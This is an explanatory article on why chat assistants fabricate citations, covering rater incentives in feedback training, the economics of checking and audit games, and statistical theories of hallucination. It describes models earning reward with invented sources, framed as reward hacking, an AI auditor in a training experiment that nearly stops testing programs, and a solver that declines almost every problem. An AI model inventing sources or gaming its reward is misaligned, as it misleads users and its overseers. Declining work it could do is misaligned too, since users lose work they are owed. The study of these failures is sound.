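# Fabricated citations from chat assistants and the cost of checking them

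## What fabricated citations are and why the cost of checking them matters

A fabricated citation is a reference to a research paper, court decision or other source that does not exist. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes produce them when a user asks for sources, and users sometimes include them in essays, journal articles and legal briefs. Fabricated citations are a kind of hallucination, a plausible but false statement generated by a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next). They are easier to check than many other hallucinations because anyone with an internet connection can search for the source.

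In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher, found a fabricated citation to his own work in a manuscript submitted to the academic journal he edits. The reference list credited him with a 2021 article called "Education governance and datafication", in volume 20, issue 3 of the *European Educational Research Journal*, pages 279 to 296. As Williamson recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he has published in that journal and researches all three subjects in the title, but he never wrote the article. The page range is also believable, and he spotted the fabrication at once only because he knows what he has written. He has since come across the phantom article in several more places, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

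Nobody has shown that a chat assistant wrote this reference. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, looked into a very similar phantom reference, credited to Williamson and a real co-author. He found that it had 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Tay suspects typos and careless copying, though the citing papers come from such poor outlets that their dates may be wrong too.

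Citations that chat assistants fabricate look real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a test of four models, describes fabricated citations that pair a well-known venue with a title it never published, shuffle surnames from the right field into a new author list, or nearly paraphrase a real title. Each field looks correct, but no real paper matches the combination. A working link is also weak evidence that a citation is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. Of the fabricated references, 33 came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real article about something else.

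A wrong year or page number is a lesser fault than fabrication. Linardon and colleagues counted a citation as real if they could trace it to a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even if other details were wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and also counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the cited work does not exist.

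A misused citation refers to a real source that does not say what the answer cites it for. Tay calls this "citation unfaithfulness" and Naboulsi calls it misgrounding. Looking up whether a source exists (an existence check) is enough to find a fabricated citation, but finding a misused one requires reading the source to see whether it supports the claim (a content check). Many people skip both. The lawyers fined $5,000 in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* believed that the invented decisions they cited were real. Kalai and Vempala (2024) mention the case as a warning in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

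### How raters shape an assistant

Developers start by training a model only to predict text. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, mentions the governor of Florida, and then produces scraps of text that look like the edges of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that another team built on the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

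Post-training makes the difference. First the developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it to respond to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Then comes feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people score highly. A rater, someone the developer pays for this, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters cannot read the millions of answers that training requires, so the developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices like this, where r is the score:

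P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Raters should split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they fit the raters' actual choices.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and developers have to limit the optimisation to keep the assistant from drifting towards bad answers that score well. Many developers add a further training stage on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

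In the basic recipe, a person judges an answer only once, when comparing it with another. If the rater does not look up a reference then, no later step will, because the reward model learns from the rater's choice and the assistant learns from the reward model. Looking it up may not help much either, since the recorded choice of answer A over answer B does not show that B lost because its fourth reference was invented. *MARCH* (2026) argues more generally that reward models reduce a many-sided judgement to one coarse score, which leaves little signal about individual claims.

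Developers can replace the rater with a model that searches the web, but this is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge answers during the first 300 steps of one training run. With 32,768 answers per step and one web search per answer, at $35 per thousand searches, the searches alone would cost $344,064. This estimate is deliberately low, since one search will not check an answer with several claims. The paper's alternative, which draws the reward from features inside a model, used about $3,800 of computing time over the same steps.

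### What it takes to check a claim

A claim's verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to find out whether it is true. Claims in the same answer can have very different verification costs, and these differences matter more here than the claims' subjects.

| What the rater must do | Example of a claim | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | The summary is under 200 words, as the user asked | Seconds |
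| Look something up | A paper with this title and these authors exists | Minutes |
| Study a source | That paper found what the answer credits it with | An hour, perhaps with training in the field |
| No available method | What a long-dead judge privately thought of a case | No amount is enough |

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, use a similar scale for the false news articles that language models can write on demand. It runs from "debunkable within one minute" to articles with several claims that need an expert, some of which may be impossible to check. They found that checking such articles with AI agents cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing them. Those are machine costs for text written to mislead, so the ratio does not apply to a paid rater reading an honest attempt at an answer, though checking probably still costs more than writing in that case.

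A citation belongs in two rows of the table, because checking whether the source exists takes minutes, while checking whether it supports the claim can take an hour. The first check also has an unusually clear answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, chose citations for a very large audit of scientific papers because a cited work either exists or does not, whereas most false statements leave room for argument.

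It is quicker to confirm a real reference than to be sure that one is fake. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for each citation, then for its full author list, then for its full title. If nothing turned up, they repeated this in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally checked the relevant issue of the journal and the publisher's website. A real paper normally turns up early in this process, but a fabricated one takes the checker through every step.

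Quick lookups can also mislead. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a phantom that enough authors have copied gets its own entry with a citation count. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom Williamson paper and was told that it existed, with a pointer to a web page that had only cited it. Legal references need a different database because the academic indexes do not hold American case law. Naboulsi's automated lookup of 40,840 model-written citations in academic and legal databases left 35% of them undecided.

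The effort of checking also depends on the checker. Williamson needed no search. Zhao and colleagues point out that less experienced authors know less of the literature, so they find it harder to notice a non-existent paper. A rater who has to judge an answer on maritime law and then one on beetles finds it harder still. The prompts that Linardon and colleagues wrote asked for at least twenty citations per review. At three minutes each, checking that the papers exist would take at least an hour, before anyone opened one.

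### Why fabricated citations survive training

The verification-cost hypothesis is that feedback training leaves errors in place when raters could check for them but find it too much work. Applied to citations, it holds that raters could catch nearly all the fabricated ones but mostly do not try, so a fake earns the same score as a real reference. This predicts that fabrication persists through feedback training. Naboulsi proposes a stronger form, which predicts that fabrication grows because training pushes the model towards it if raters like answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. Naboulsi classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at the thing it stands for.

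One explanation for why human feedback works is that people can judge answers better than models can write them. Someone who could never write a decent sonnet can often pick the better of two, and thousands of such choices can train a model to write sonnets that the rater could not. This explanation requires judging to be easy, as it is for tone, clarity and obedience to instructions. Models can write citations with almost no effort, while checking them is tedious, though well within an ordinary person's ability. If raters miss errors that a few minutes with a search engine would expose, there is little reason to trust their judgment of claims that take an hour's reading or a specialist to check. If they miss these errors because checking is tedious, better pay for their time and better lookup tools would fix the problem, but neither would help if raters lacked the ability to check.

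Two rival explanations for fabricated citations don't involve the raters. The thin-data explanation, which has a statistical theory behind it, is that a model fills in a plausible reference when its training text contained too little about the real one. The instruction-following explanation is that a model asked for sources supplies them whether or not it has any.

If the verification-cost hypothesis is right, feedback training should remove errors that are visible on the page much faster than it removes fabricated citations. Raters who look nothing up should score real and fabricated references alike. Misused citations should be the hardest to remove, because checking what a paper says takes more work than checking that it exists. If raters get a lookup tool, or a program checks that every reference exists, fabricated citations should become less common, while misused ones should stay roughly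 as common as before.

If thin training data causes fabrication, models should get famous papers right and invent details for little-known ones. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tests this by using a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often the paper appears in training text. The thin-data explanation also predicts that base models, which have not been trained on human ratings, already fabricate citations.

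If the instruction-following explanation is right, fabrication should depend on how the request is worded. It should rise sharply when the user demands two references and fall when the user says it is fine to admit not knowing. It should also appear early in post-training, because a model learns to do what the user asks from worked examples, before any rater compares two answers.

Naboulsi tried to separate inability from incentive by asking models about well-known sources, real but rarely cited sources, and sources that do not exist. Naboulsi reasoned that a model limited only by recall should behave the same on the rarely cited and non-existent sources, since it can produce neither, whereas a model that training has rewarded for fabricating should treat them differently, since the honest answers differ. The first prediction is sound, but the second is doubtful, because a rater who looks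 nothing up cannot tell a question with an obscure answer from one with no answer, and would reward a fabricated citation equally on both.

The explanations can also be true together. Thin data may explain why a model fabricates a citation, and the raters' failure to check citations may explain why training did not remove the problem. Raters cannot teach a model about papers it never learned, but they can teach it abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it knows of no source. They will do so only if they prefer abstention to a confident fake reference, which requires knowing that the reference is fake. Instruction-following is harder to separate from the raters' influence, since raters reward compliance too. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following could explain the same results, and that proving the reward is the cause would take an experiment that changes the reward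 during training.

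## The economics of checking: when a rater will look up a citation

Since the 1960s, economists have studied when it is worth checking someone else's work, in areas such as policing, insurance and car repair. Their research makes the verification-cost hypothesis precise enough to test and corrects a natural guess about where an assistant's errors should be most common.

### When a lookup pays

Take a rater looking at one citation. Let q be the chance that it is fake, S the rater's gain from catching a fake, and c the cost of looking it up. A rater who weighs only these will check when

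q × S > c

As an illustration, if a lookup takes four minutes and the rater earns $30 an hour, c is $2. Say the developer re-examines one comparison in twenty and docks the rater $20 for a missed fake, so missing one costs $1 on average. If one citation in five is fake, a check has a 20% chance of avoiding that $1 penalty. It is worth only $0.20, so the rater doesn't check. More fabrication would not change this, because even a check that was certain to find a fake would save $1 and cost $2. With one citation in five fake, checking would pay if the expected penalty rose above $10 or if the lookup took less than 24 seconds.

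Suppose the same citation reaches the opposing lawyer in a court case, who charges $400 an hour. Four minutes of checking costs about $27. If exposing an invented decision is worth $5,000 to the lawyer's side, a 20% chance of doing so is worth $1,000, so the lawyer checks. Checking would still be worthwhile if only one citation in 180 were fake. The lawyer's time costs thirteen times as much as the rater's, but the gain from catching a fake is 5,000 times as large.

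A rater gains from looking up a citation only because someone else re-examines the work, so the developer has to check the raters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, cites a result by David Rahman that occasional tests with deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. For citations, the developer could do this with little effort by planting references it knows to be fake and seeing which raters notice.

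Pay can also discourage the rater from checking. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the general problem in 1991, using a worker who has several tasks. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe it as splitting one job into several dimensions of effort. If the employer pays only for the tasks it can measure, the worker neglects the others. Suppose a rater gets $3 per comparison and finishes one every six minutes, or $30 an hour. Looking up five references for each comparison adds twenty minutes and cuts the hourly pay to about $7. The incentive to check is even weaker if the developer scores raters by how often they agree with one another. When most raters look nothing up, a rater who finds the fake and votes against the better-looking answer is in the minority, and S is negative. One remedy from this line of research is to have some people judge the writing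 and others, on different pay, look up the references.

Economists also sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only once they have it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. A repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who has paid the bill but still worries that the garage charged for work it never did.

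A rater can check whether a cited paper exists before choosing an answer, so its existence is a search good. For a rater without training in the field, at least, whether the paper supports the claim is closer to a credence good, which buyers can't easily judge even after buying it. But a rater who finds that lookups aren't worth the effort will take the paper's existence on trust too.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach much the same checking condition in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. Their version of S is smaller than the raw value of a correct answer, because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong. The chance of spotting an error also depends on the worker's skill at checking. The worker therefore switches abruptly between these options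 at a threshold, and a small difference in skill can determine whether someone checks.

Better AI raises that threshold. With the paper's default settings and a worker of middling speed, checking becomes worthwhile at a skill level of about 0.18 when the AI system gets 65% of tasks right, and at about 0.63 when it gets 90% right. In the rater's condition, this corresponds to a lower q with S and c unchanged. When fakes are rarer, raters check less often, so each remaining fake is more likely to go undetected.

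In the same paper's variations on the set-up, workers check less under a time limit or if they overrate the system. They check more if the institution can see the checking and pays for it directly. Paying for checks this way suits citations well because a search leaves a record, so a developer could pay for each logged lookup, whether or not the rater found a fake.

Workers and users with different stakes will develop different checking habits. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes low-trust users who end up checking only high-stakes outputs, and others who prioritize volume. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), a service that buys a language model from a supplier puts more effort into checking as its share of high-stakes users rises. By the same logic, if most users of a chat assistant want recipes and holiday plans, its developer has little reason to pay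 for citation lookups, and the few lawyers who use it get an assistant trained for other users' needs.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to spread. They argue that the cost of producing work with AI keeps falling while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so using unverified output becomes "privately rational". The person who skips the check keeps the time saved, and others bear most of the harm. In the example above, the rater saves $2, and a lawyer the rater never meets spends $27. Catalini, Hui and Wu also point out that people could verify the output of the first popular uses of AI, such as chat and images, in seconds. A list of references looks just as easy to verify but takes longer.

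### How often someone would have to check

Turn now from the rater to the assistant in training. Suppose that an invented citation scores +1 if nobody checks it and −P if a rater catches it, and that leaving the citation out scores 0. If raters check a share k of citations and catch every fake they check, the average score for inventing one is

(1 − k) × 1 − k × P = 1 − k(1 + P)

The expected reward for inventing a citation is above zero as long as k, the share of citations that raters check, is less than 1/(1 + P), where P is the penalty for being caught. With a penalty of 3, raters would have to check 25% of citations to remove the incentive to invent them. With a penalty of 19 they would have to check 5%, and with a penalty of 99 only 1%.

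Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, centred the economics of law enforcement on the trade-off between spending more to catch offenders and punishing them more harshly. Catching people is expensive and fining them is cheap, so governments are tempted to catch few and fine them heavily. The temptation should be stronger in AI training, where a penalty is only a number and nobody suffers an unjust sentence.

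In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) also gives a good argument for checking only some cases. One party knows how much it has earned, and the other can find out only through a costly audit. Under the best fixed rule, the informed party pays a set amount and faces no audit, unless its earnings are so low that it asks for one. Bonds work roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the audit, and the same reasoning explains why insurers don't investigate losses below the deductible. Townsend then shows that random audits can leave both parties better off than a fixed rule.

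Only the case for random audits applies to citations. A bondholder who receives the promised payment has no need to audit, because they already have the money they were owed. Receiving a citation doesn't show that the source exists, since a fake is no harder for the assistant to produce than a real one. Applied literally, Townsend's fixed rule would require auditing an assistant that admits to knowing no source, but not one that supplies twenty.

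### Why rare checks and heavy penalties fall short

If a 5% checking rate would be enough, why didn't developers solve the problem years ago by checking a few references and punishing fakes severely? One reason is that feedback usually comes from raters comparing two answers, and the worst that can happen to either answer is that it loses, so raters have no way to punish a fake severely.

Suppose raters always prefer an answer with a citation to one without, unless they check the citation and find it fake. If they check a fraction k of citations, an answer with an invented citation beats one that leaves it out in 1 − k of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula scores the answer with the invented citation ln((1 − k)/k) points higher. At a checking rate of 5%, the advantage is about 2.9 points, and it disappears only when raters check half of all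 citations. If raters pick the cited answer only 60% of the time when they don't check, they still need to check one citation in six to remove the advantage.

A developer could let raters record a heavier penalty than a lost comparison, but the penalty reaches the assistant through a reward model, which cannot look anything up. The reward model may recognise famous papers from its training text, but it will tend to give an obscure real paper and an invented one the same score, the average for citations that look like them. Suppose the penalty is 19, raters check 5% of citations, and one citation in five is fake. Real citations score 1 and fakes average 0, so the reward model gives anything that looks like a citation about 0.8. Leaving the citation out scores 0, so the assistant is still rewarded for inventing one. If raters checked 25% of citations, the average would fall to zero, which would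 remove the reward for inventing citations but also the reward for real ones.

The developer can get round this by applying the penalty directly to the answer in which a search found the fake, without using the reward model. Searching for one answer in twenty would cut the $344,064 search bill in *Features as Rewards* to about $17,200. This scheme is much better, but rare, heavy penalties give a noisy signal. With a penalty of 19 and a checking rate of 10%, an invented citation scores +1 when unchecked and −19 when checked, for an average of −1. It would take roughly 150 such citations to distinguish that average clearly from zero.

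Scores also become noisier when raters mark real citations as fake. Automated lookups like Naboulsi's leave many citations undecided, and a hurried checker may count "not found" as "fake". If raters can't find a fifth of the real references they check and mark them as fake, the average score of a real reference under the same scheme drops from 1 to 0.6. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol in which a judge reviews a random sample of answers that an auditor has passed. It deters errors only if the judge is more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, by a margin large enough to offset what the error would have earned.

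The last difficulty is that an assistant under a heavy penalty may stop citing altogether, because it often cannot tell whether a reference it half remembers is real. If raters checked every citation and the penalty were 19, citing would raise the assistant's expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 95%, so it would withhold many real and useful references.

Agarwal and colleagues found an extreme form of this when they trained a small language model to write programs. The model earned 1 point for a correct program, 0.1 for declining, and nothing for a wrong one. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of the test problems and solved 1.5%. It also declined all 400 problems in a second set. Declining this often seems a poor strategy even under that reward, because a similar model at the start of training was wrong on 62% of the test problems, so attempting them all could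 have earned up to 0.38 points each.

### When raters and assistants respond to each other

So far the checking rate and the share of fakes have been fixed, but in practice each depends on the other. Raters have less reason to check when fakes are rare, and fabrication is rewarded more when nobody checks. Economists call this an inspection game.

Suppose raters check often. Inventing stops paying, the fakes disappear, and the raters find that their lookups turn up nothing. They stop checking, inventing pays again, and the fakes return. Things can stand still only where neither side gains by changing. Raters are indifferent when q × S = c, and the assistant is indifferent at the penalty threshold, so

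q = c/S  and  k = 1/(1 + P)

The share of fake citations, q, rises in proportion to c/S, the cost of a lookup divided by the gain from a catch, until it reaches a ceiling. An assistant has real references for some of its claims, so q is highest when it invents references for all the others. Suppose the ceiling is 30% and a catch is worth $10 to the rater. Then 10% of citations are fake if a lookup costs $1, 20% if it costs $2, and 30% if it costs $3. Above $3, a lookup costs more than the rater can expect to gain from it, so nobody checks, and the share of fakes stays at 30% however high the cost.

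The size of the penalty does not appear in the formula for q. A heavier penalty makes raters check less, and the share of fakes ends up the same. Political scientists and economists call this the paradox of penalties. To reduce fabrication, the developer has to make lookups cheaper or pay raters more for each fake they catch. Raising the reward from $10 to $20 would cut the share of fakes from 20% to 10%.

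The equilibrium rate of misconduct also depends only on the auditor's payoffs in a slightly richer game that Agarwal and colleagues set up between a "solver", which answers, and an "auditor", which can inspect the answer. Their auditor may also lose something whenever an inspection finds nothing wrong, which encourages misconduct. If each fruitless lookup cost the rater an extra $2, say through a complaint about slow work, the share of fakes would rise from 20% to 33% with a $2 lookup and a $10 reward.

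They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to break the program or let it pass. With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor almost stopped writing tests, and midway through training it let 99.7% of programs pass. The solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out problems at the end of training, hardly better than at the start. When an outer program kept switching between eight sets of rewards, the solver's error rate fell from 62% to 29%, largely because it learned to decline problems it would have got wrong.

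Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's collapse to correct programs becoming common, which would fit the theory. But that can't be the only cause, because 60% of answers on the held-out problems were still wrong. The auditor also lost 2 points for a malformed test and gained only 1 for a catch, so it may have learned that trying to catch errors was risky. Either way, checking lost more points than it earned, and the auditor stopped. This was one training run on programming problems, where a computer can determine who was right. With citations, somebody has to pay for the lookup to find out.

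The game is a poor description of feedback training in other respects. The training algorithm makes an assistant more likely to repeat those of its answers that scored well, which is all "incentive" means here, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The assistant does not estimate the checking rate and plan around it. An assistant that never happens to write "I know of no source" cannot learn from training that the phrase would have scored better. And the small model that declined nearly every programming problem was not following its best strategy.

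The two sides also don't usually adjust at the same time. Raters commonly make their choices before the assistant trains on them, so the checking rate is fixed during training and the formula with c/S no longer applies. If the rate is below the threshold, training pushes invention up towards the ceiling, and if it is above, training pushes invention down towards zero. Something like the inspection game can emerge only over successive rounds, as raters see newer answers and adjust how often they check to how often they find a fake. Even then, the two rates may never settle. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, learning does not generally lead to the equilibrium, and learners in such games can cycle.

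People don't play the inspection game quite as theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, heavier punishment reduced inspection, as expected, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory allows, so penalties may be of some use. Raters also differ in how conscientious they are. Some will look up a reference for no reward, while others trust any reference with a volume and page number.

Only the direction of the effect survives these objections. There should be fewer fabricated citations when lookups are cheap and raters are paid well for catching fakes. Once a lookup costs more than a rater could ever earn from it, raising the cost further should make no difference.

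### Errors made and errors discovered

In theory, the errors left after feedback training rise with the effort c needed to check a claim and then stay level. They do not peak among claims that raters could check but find too much work. To the rater, a claim that no one can check is just one with an extremely high c, so training does no more to remove errors from it than from a claim that takes an hour to verify.

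A peak does appear if one counts the errors that people know about. An error becomes known only if somebody later finds it, so

known errors = errors made × chance of later discovery

As the cost of checking rises, errors become more common. They also become less likely to be discovered, because editors, opposing lawyers and readers face higher costs too. The illustrative figures below use the same $10 reward for a catch and 30% ceiling, with invented discovery rates.

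| Claim | Cost of checking | Errors made | Chance of later discovery | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is under 200 words | $0.10 | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| This paper exists | $2 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| This paper found what the answer says | $30 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| A long-dead judge privately disliked the ruling | No method | 30% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, fabricated citations are by far the best-known kind of error, though misused citations are 50% more common. Fabricated citations would still be the best known if raters checked nothing. If a catch were worth only $1 to raters, they would look up no references, and fabricated and misused citations would both be at the 30% ceiling. Known errors would then be 18% for fabricated citations and 3% for misused ones, only because later readers find fabricated citations more easily.

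Counts of fabricated citations, whether in court filings or reference lists, include only the ones someone found. To estimate the total, one has to divide by the chance of discovery, which is seldom known. That chance depends on who is reading. Opposing lawyers get paid to find fakes, while hardly anyone looks up the references in a student's essay, so an assistant that fabricates equally often in both settings will seem to do more damage in law than in a classroom. The chance can also change over time. When a cheap lookup tool arrives, people find fakes they would once have missed, so the number of known fabrications can rise even while assistants are inventing fewer.

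## Statistical reasons why models invent references

Even if raters looked up every reference, there would still be reasons to expect fabricated citations. One is how a base model learns to predict text, before raters see any answers. Another is the tests developers use to compare finished assistants.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone's predictive text should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write such sentences. But if the same software writes whole sentences about people's lunches, nearly all of them will be false. To predict text well, a model has to give some probability to lunches it has never read about. When it writes by drawing from its predictions, it states some of those lunches as fact.

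Kalai and Vempala's proof relies on calibration, a match between predicted probabilities and how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. This is a weak requirement, since someone who forecasts the yearly average every day also meets it. Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to the facts in a model's output rather than its words, because one fact can be worded in many ways. The facts that a calibrated model states with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

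Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. If the model gives some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling the whole group down would improve its predictions, so training tends to make that change (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

The proof also needs an estimate of how much is missing from the training text. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the items that appeared exactly once. Their share of all observations is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new.

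Suppose a tiny training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and three obituaries each give the birthday of a different private person. If we remove one statement at random, the same birthday will still appear among the other nine unless the removed statement came from an obituary, which happens three times in ten. So about 30% of the birthday statements in further text should concern people the model has never read about.

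A model that only repeated birthdays from its training data would never be wrong, but it would not be calibrated, because those birthdays account for only about 70% of real birthday statements. A calibrated model puts the other 30% of its probability on people missing from its training data. For each of them, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 29.9% of the model's birthday statements are false.

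Kalai and Vempala's general result says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ plausible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With ten documents the last term would swallow the estimate, but with 100 million it is less than 0.1%. The term before it is negligible for references, because there are vastly more plausible combinations of authors and title than there are papers. The bound is also about as high as it could be. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated procedure, useless as a language model, that memorises its training facts and hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once.

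The proof assumes ideal conditions in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and nobody prompts the model. It also assumes that no statement absent from the training text looks more likely to be true than any other. This last assumption suits facts such as people's birthdays or what they ate for lunch, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, so the theory gives no reason to expect wrong sums.

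Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler condition called innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. In the same idealised setting, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it innovates it almost certainly will. Under its weaker assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound shrank as the training text grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava showed that more data alone does not solve it if the model keeps producing new statements. This is close to common sense for references, since a title that a model makes up is very unlikely to belong to a real paper.

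### Why references should be an exception

Kalai and Vempala note that their theory gives little statistical reason for models to invent references. Researchers publish to be noticed, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. If nearly every reference occurs several times in the training text, the share seen exactly once is close to zero, and so is the lower bound. Kalai and Vempala make an exception only for very recent publications, such as those from the last day, which other pages have not yet mentioned.

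So something else must explain the fakes, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity. A model may have far more parameters than there are papers, but those parameters also have to store everything else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the 2025 paper that *Nature* published in 2026, treats fake references as a likely result of a poor model, meaning one that fits the facts badly however much text it sees. An extreme example is a program that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

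Large models probably have enough capacity to store references. If there were 100 million papers and each reference took 100 characters, the full list would come to 10 billion characters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. But training favours whatever improves prediction across all text, and memorising a page number that occurs four times improves it very little. In theory, a reference mentioned twice no longer counts as a fact seen only once, but GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer-science papers almost word for word only when they had more than about 1,000 citations, according to *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. The thin-data explanation therefore needs modifying, because the model may have seen a reference more than once but still not often enough to retain it. Kalai and Vempala propose letting the model consult a database as it writes, which would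 help even if the database contained only the training text.

The exception looks weaker for court decisions, which Kalai and Vempala do not discuss. Their argument depends on authors advertising their work, and few judges advertise routine rulings. Later opinions cite a leading case thousands of times, but a minor procedural order may appear only on one court website and in commercial databases that the training text leaves out. Developers also remove duplicate pages, so a ruling posted on three websites may appear in the training text once.

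The training text contains no papers published after the developer collected it, and the assistant may stay in use for a year or more. A user who asks for the latest research wants those papers, but the assistant can't access them unless it can search the web.

A low average can also hide many obscure works, because the Good–Turing estimate counts mentions, not papers. Suppose the training text mentions 500 papers 100 times each and another 500 papers once each. The second group makes up half of the papers but only 1% of the 50,500 mentions. A base model writing references at random would seldom need to go beyond its training text. But users do not ask at random, and someone researching a narrow point of maritime law mostly wants the obscure half. The *Nature* version extends the theorem to prompted models by assuming that users' questions resemble the training text, and notes that error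 rates may be higher when they don't. Kalai and Vempala's exception therefore holds when references are generated about as often as people cite them, but much less well when people ask an assistant to find them.

### Exams that reward guessing

A developer can remove a base model's errors in post-training by giving up calibration and teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. But when they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

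They argue that developers judge assistants much as schools judge students, in exams that give no marks for a blank. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A blind guess at someone's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. However unsure a model is, guessing never scores worse than abstaining and usually scores a little better.

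*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6. These scores matter even if they are never part of the training reward, because developers use them to choose between training data, algorithms and finished models.

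Accuracy scores can hide how often a model is wrong. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When the question included an instruction to guess rather than abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, which means fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

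Kalai and colleagues would change the grading and state the new rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right:

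| Confidence threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2. The formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.

If an assistant is asked for twenty references and each one it gives is 95% likely to be real, the chance that all twenty are real is only 36%. If a single fake makes the whole answer wrong, then under the rule an assistant with a threshold of 0.75 should stop at five.

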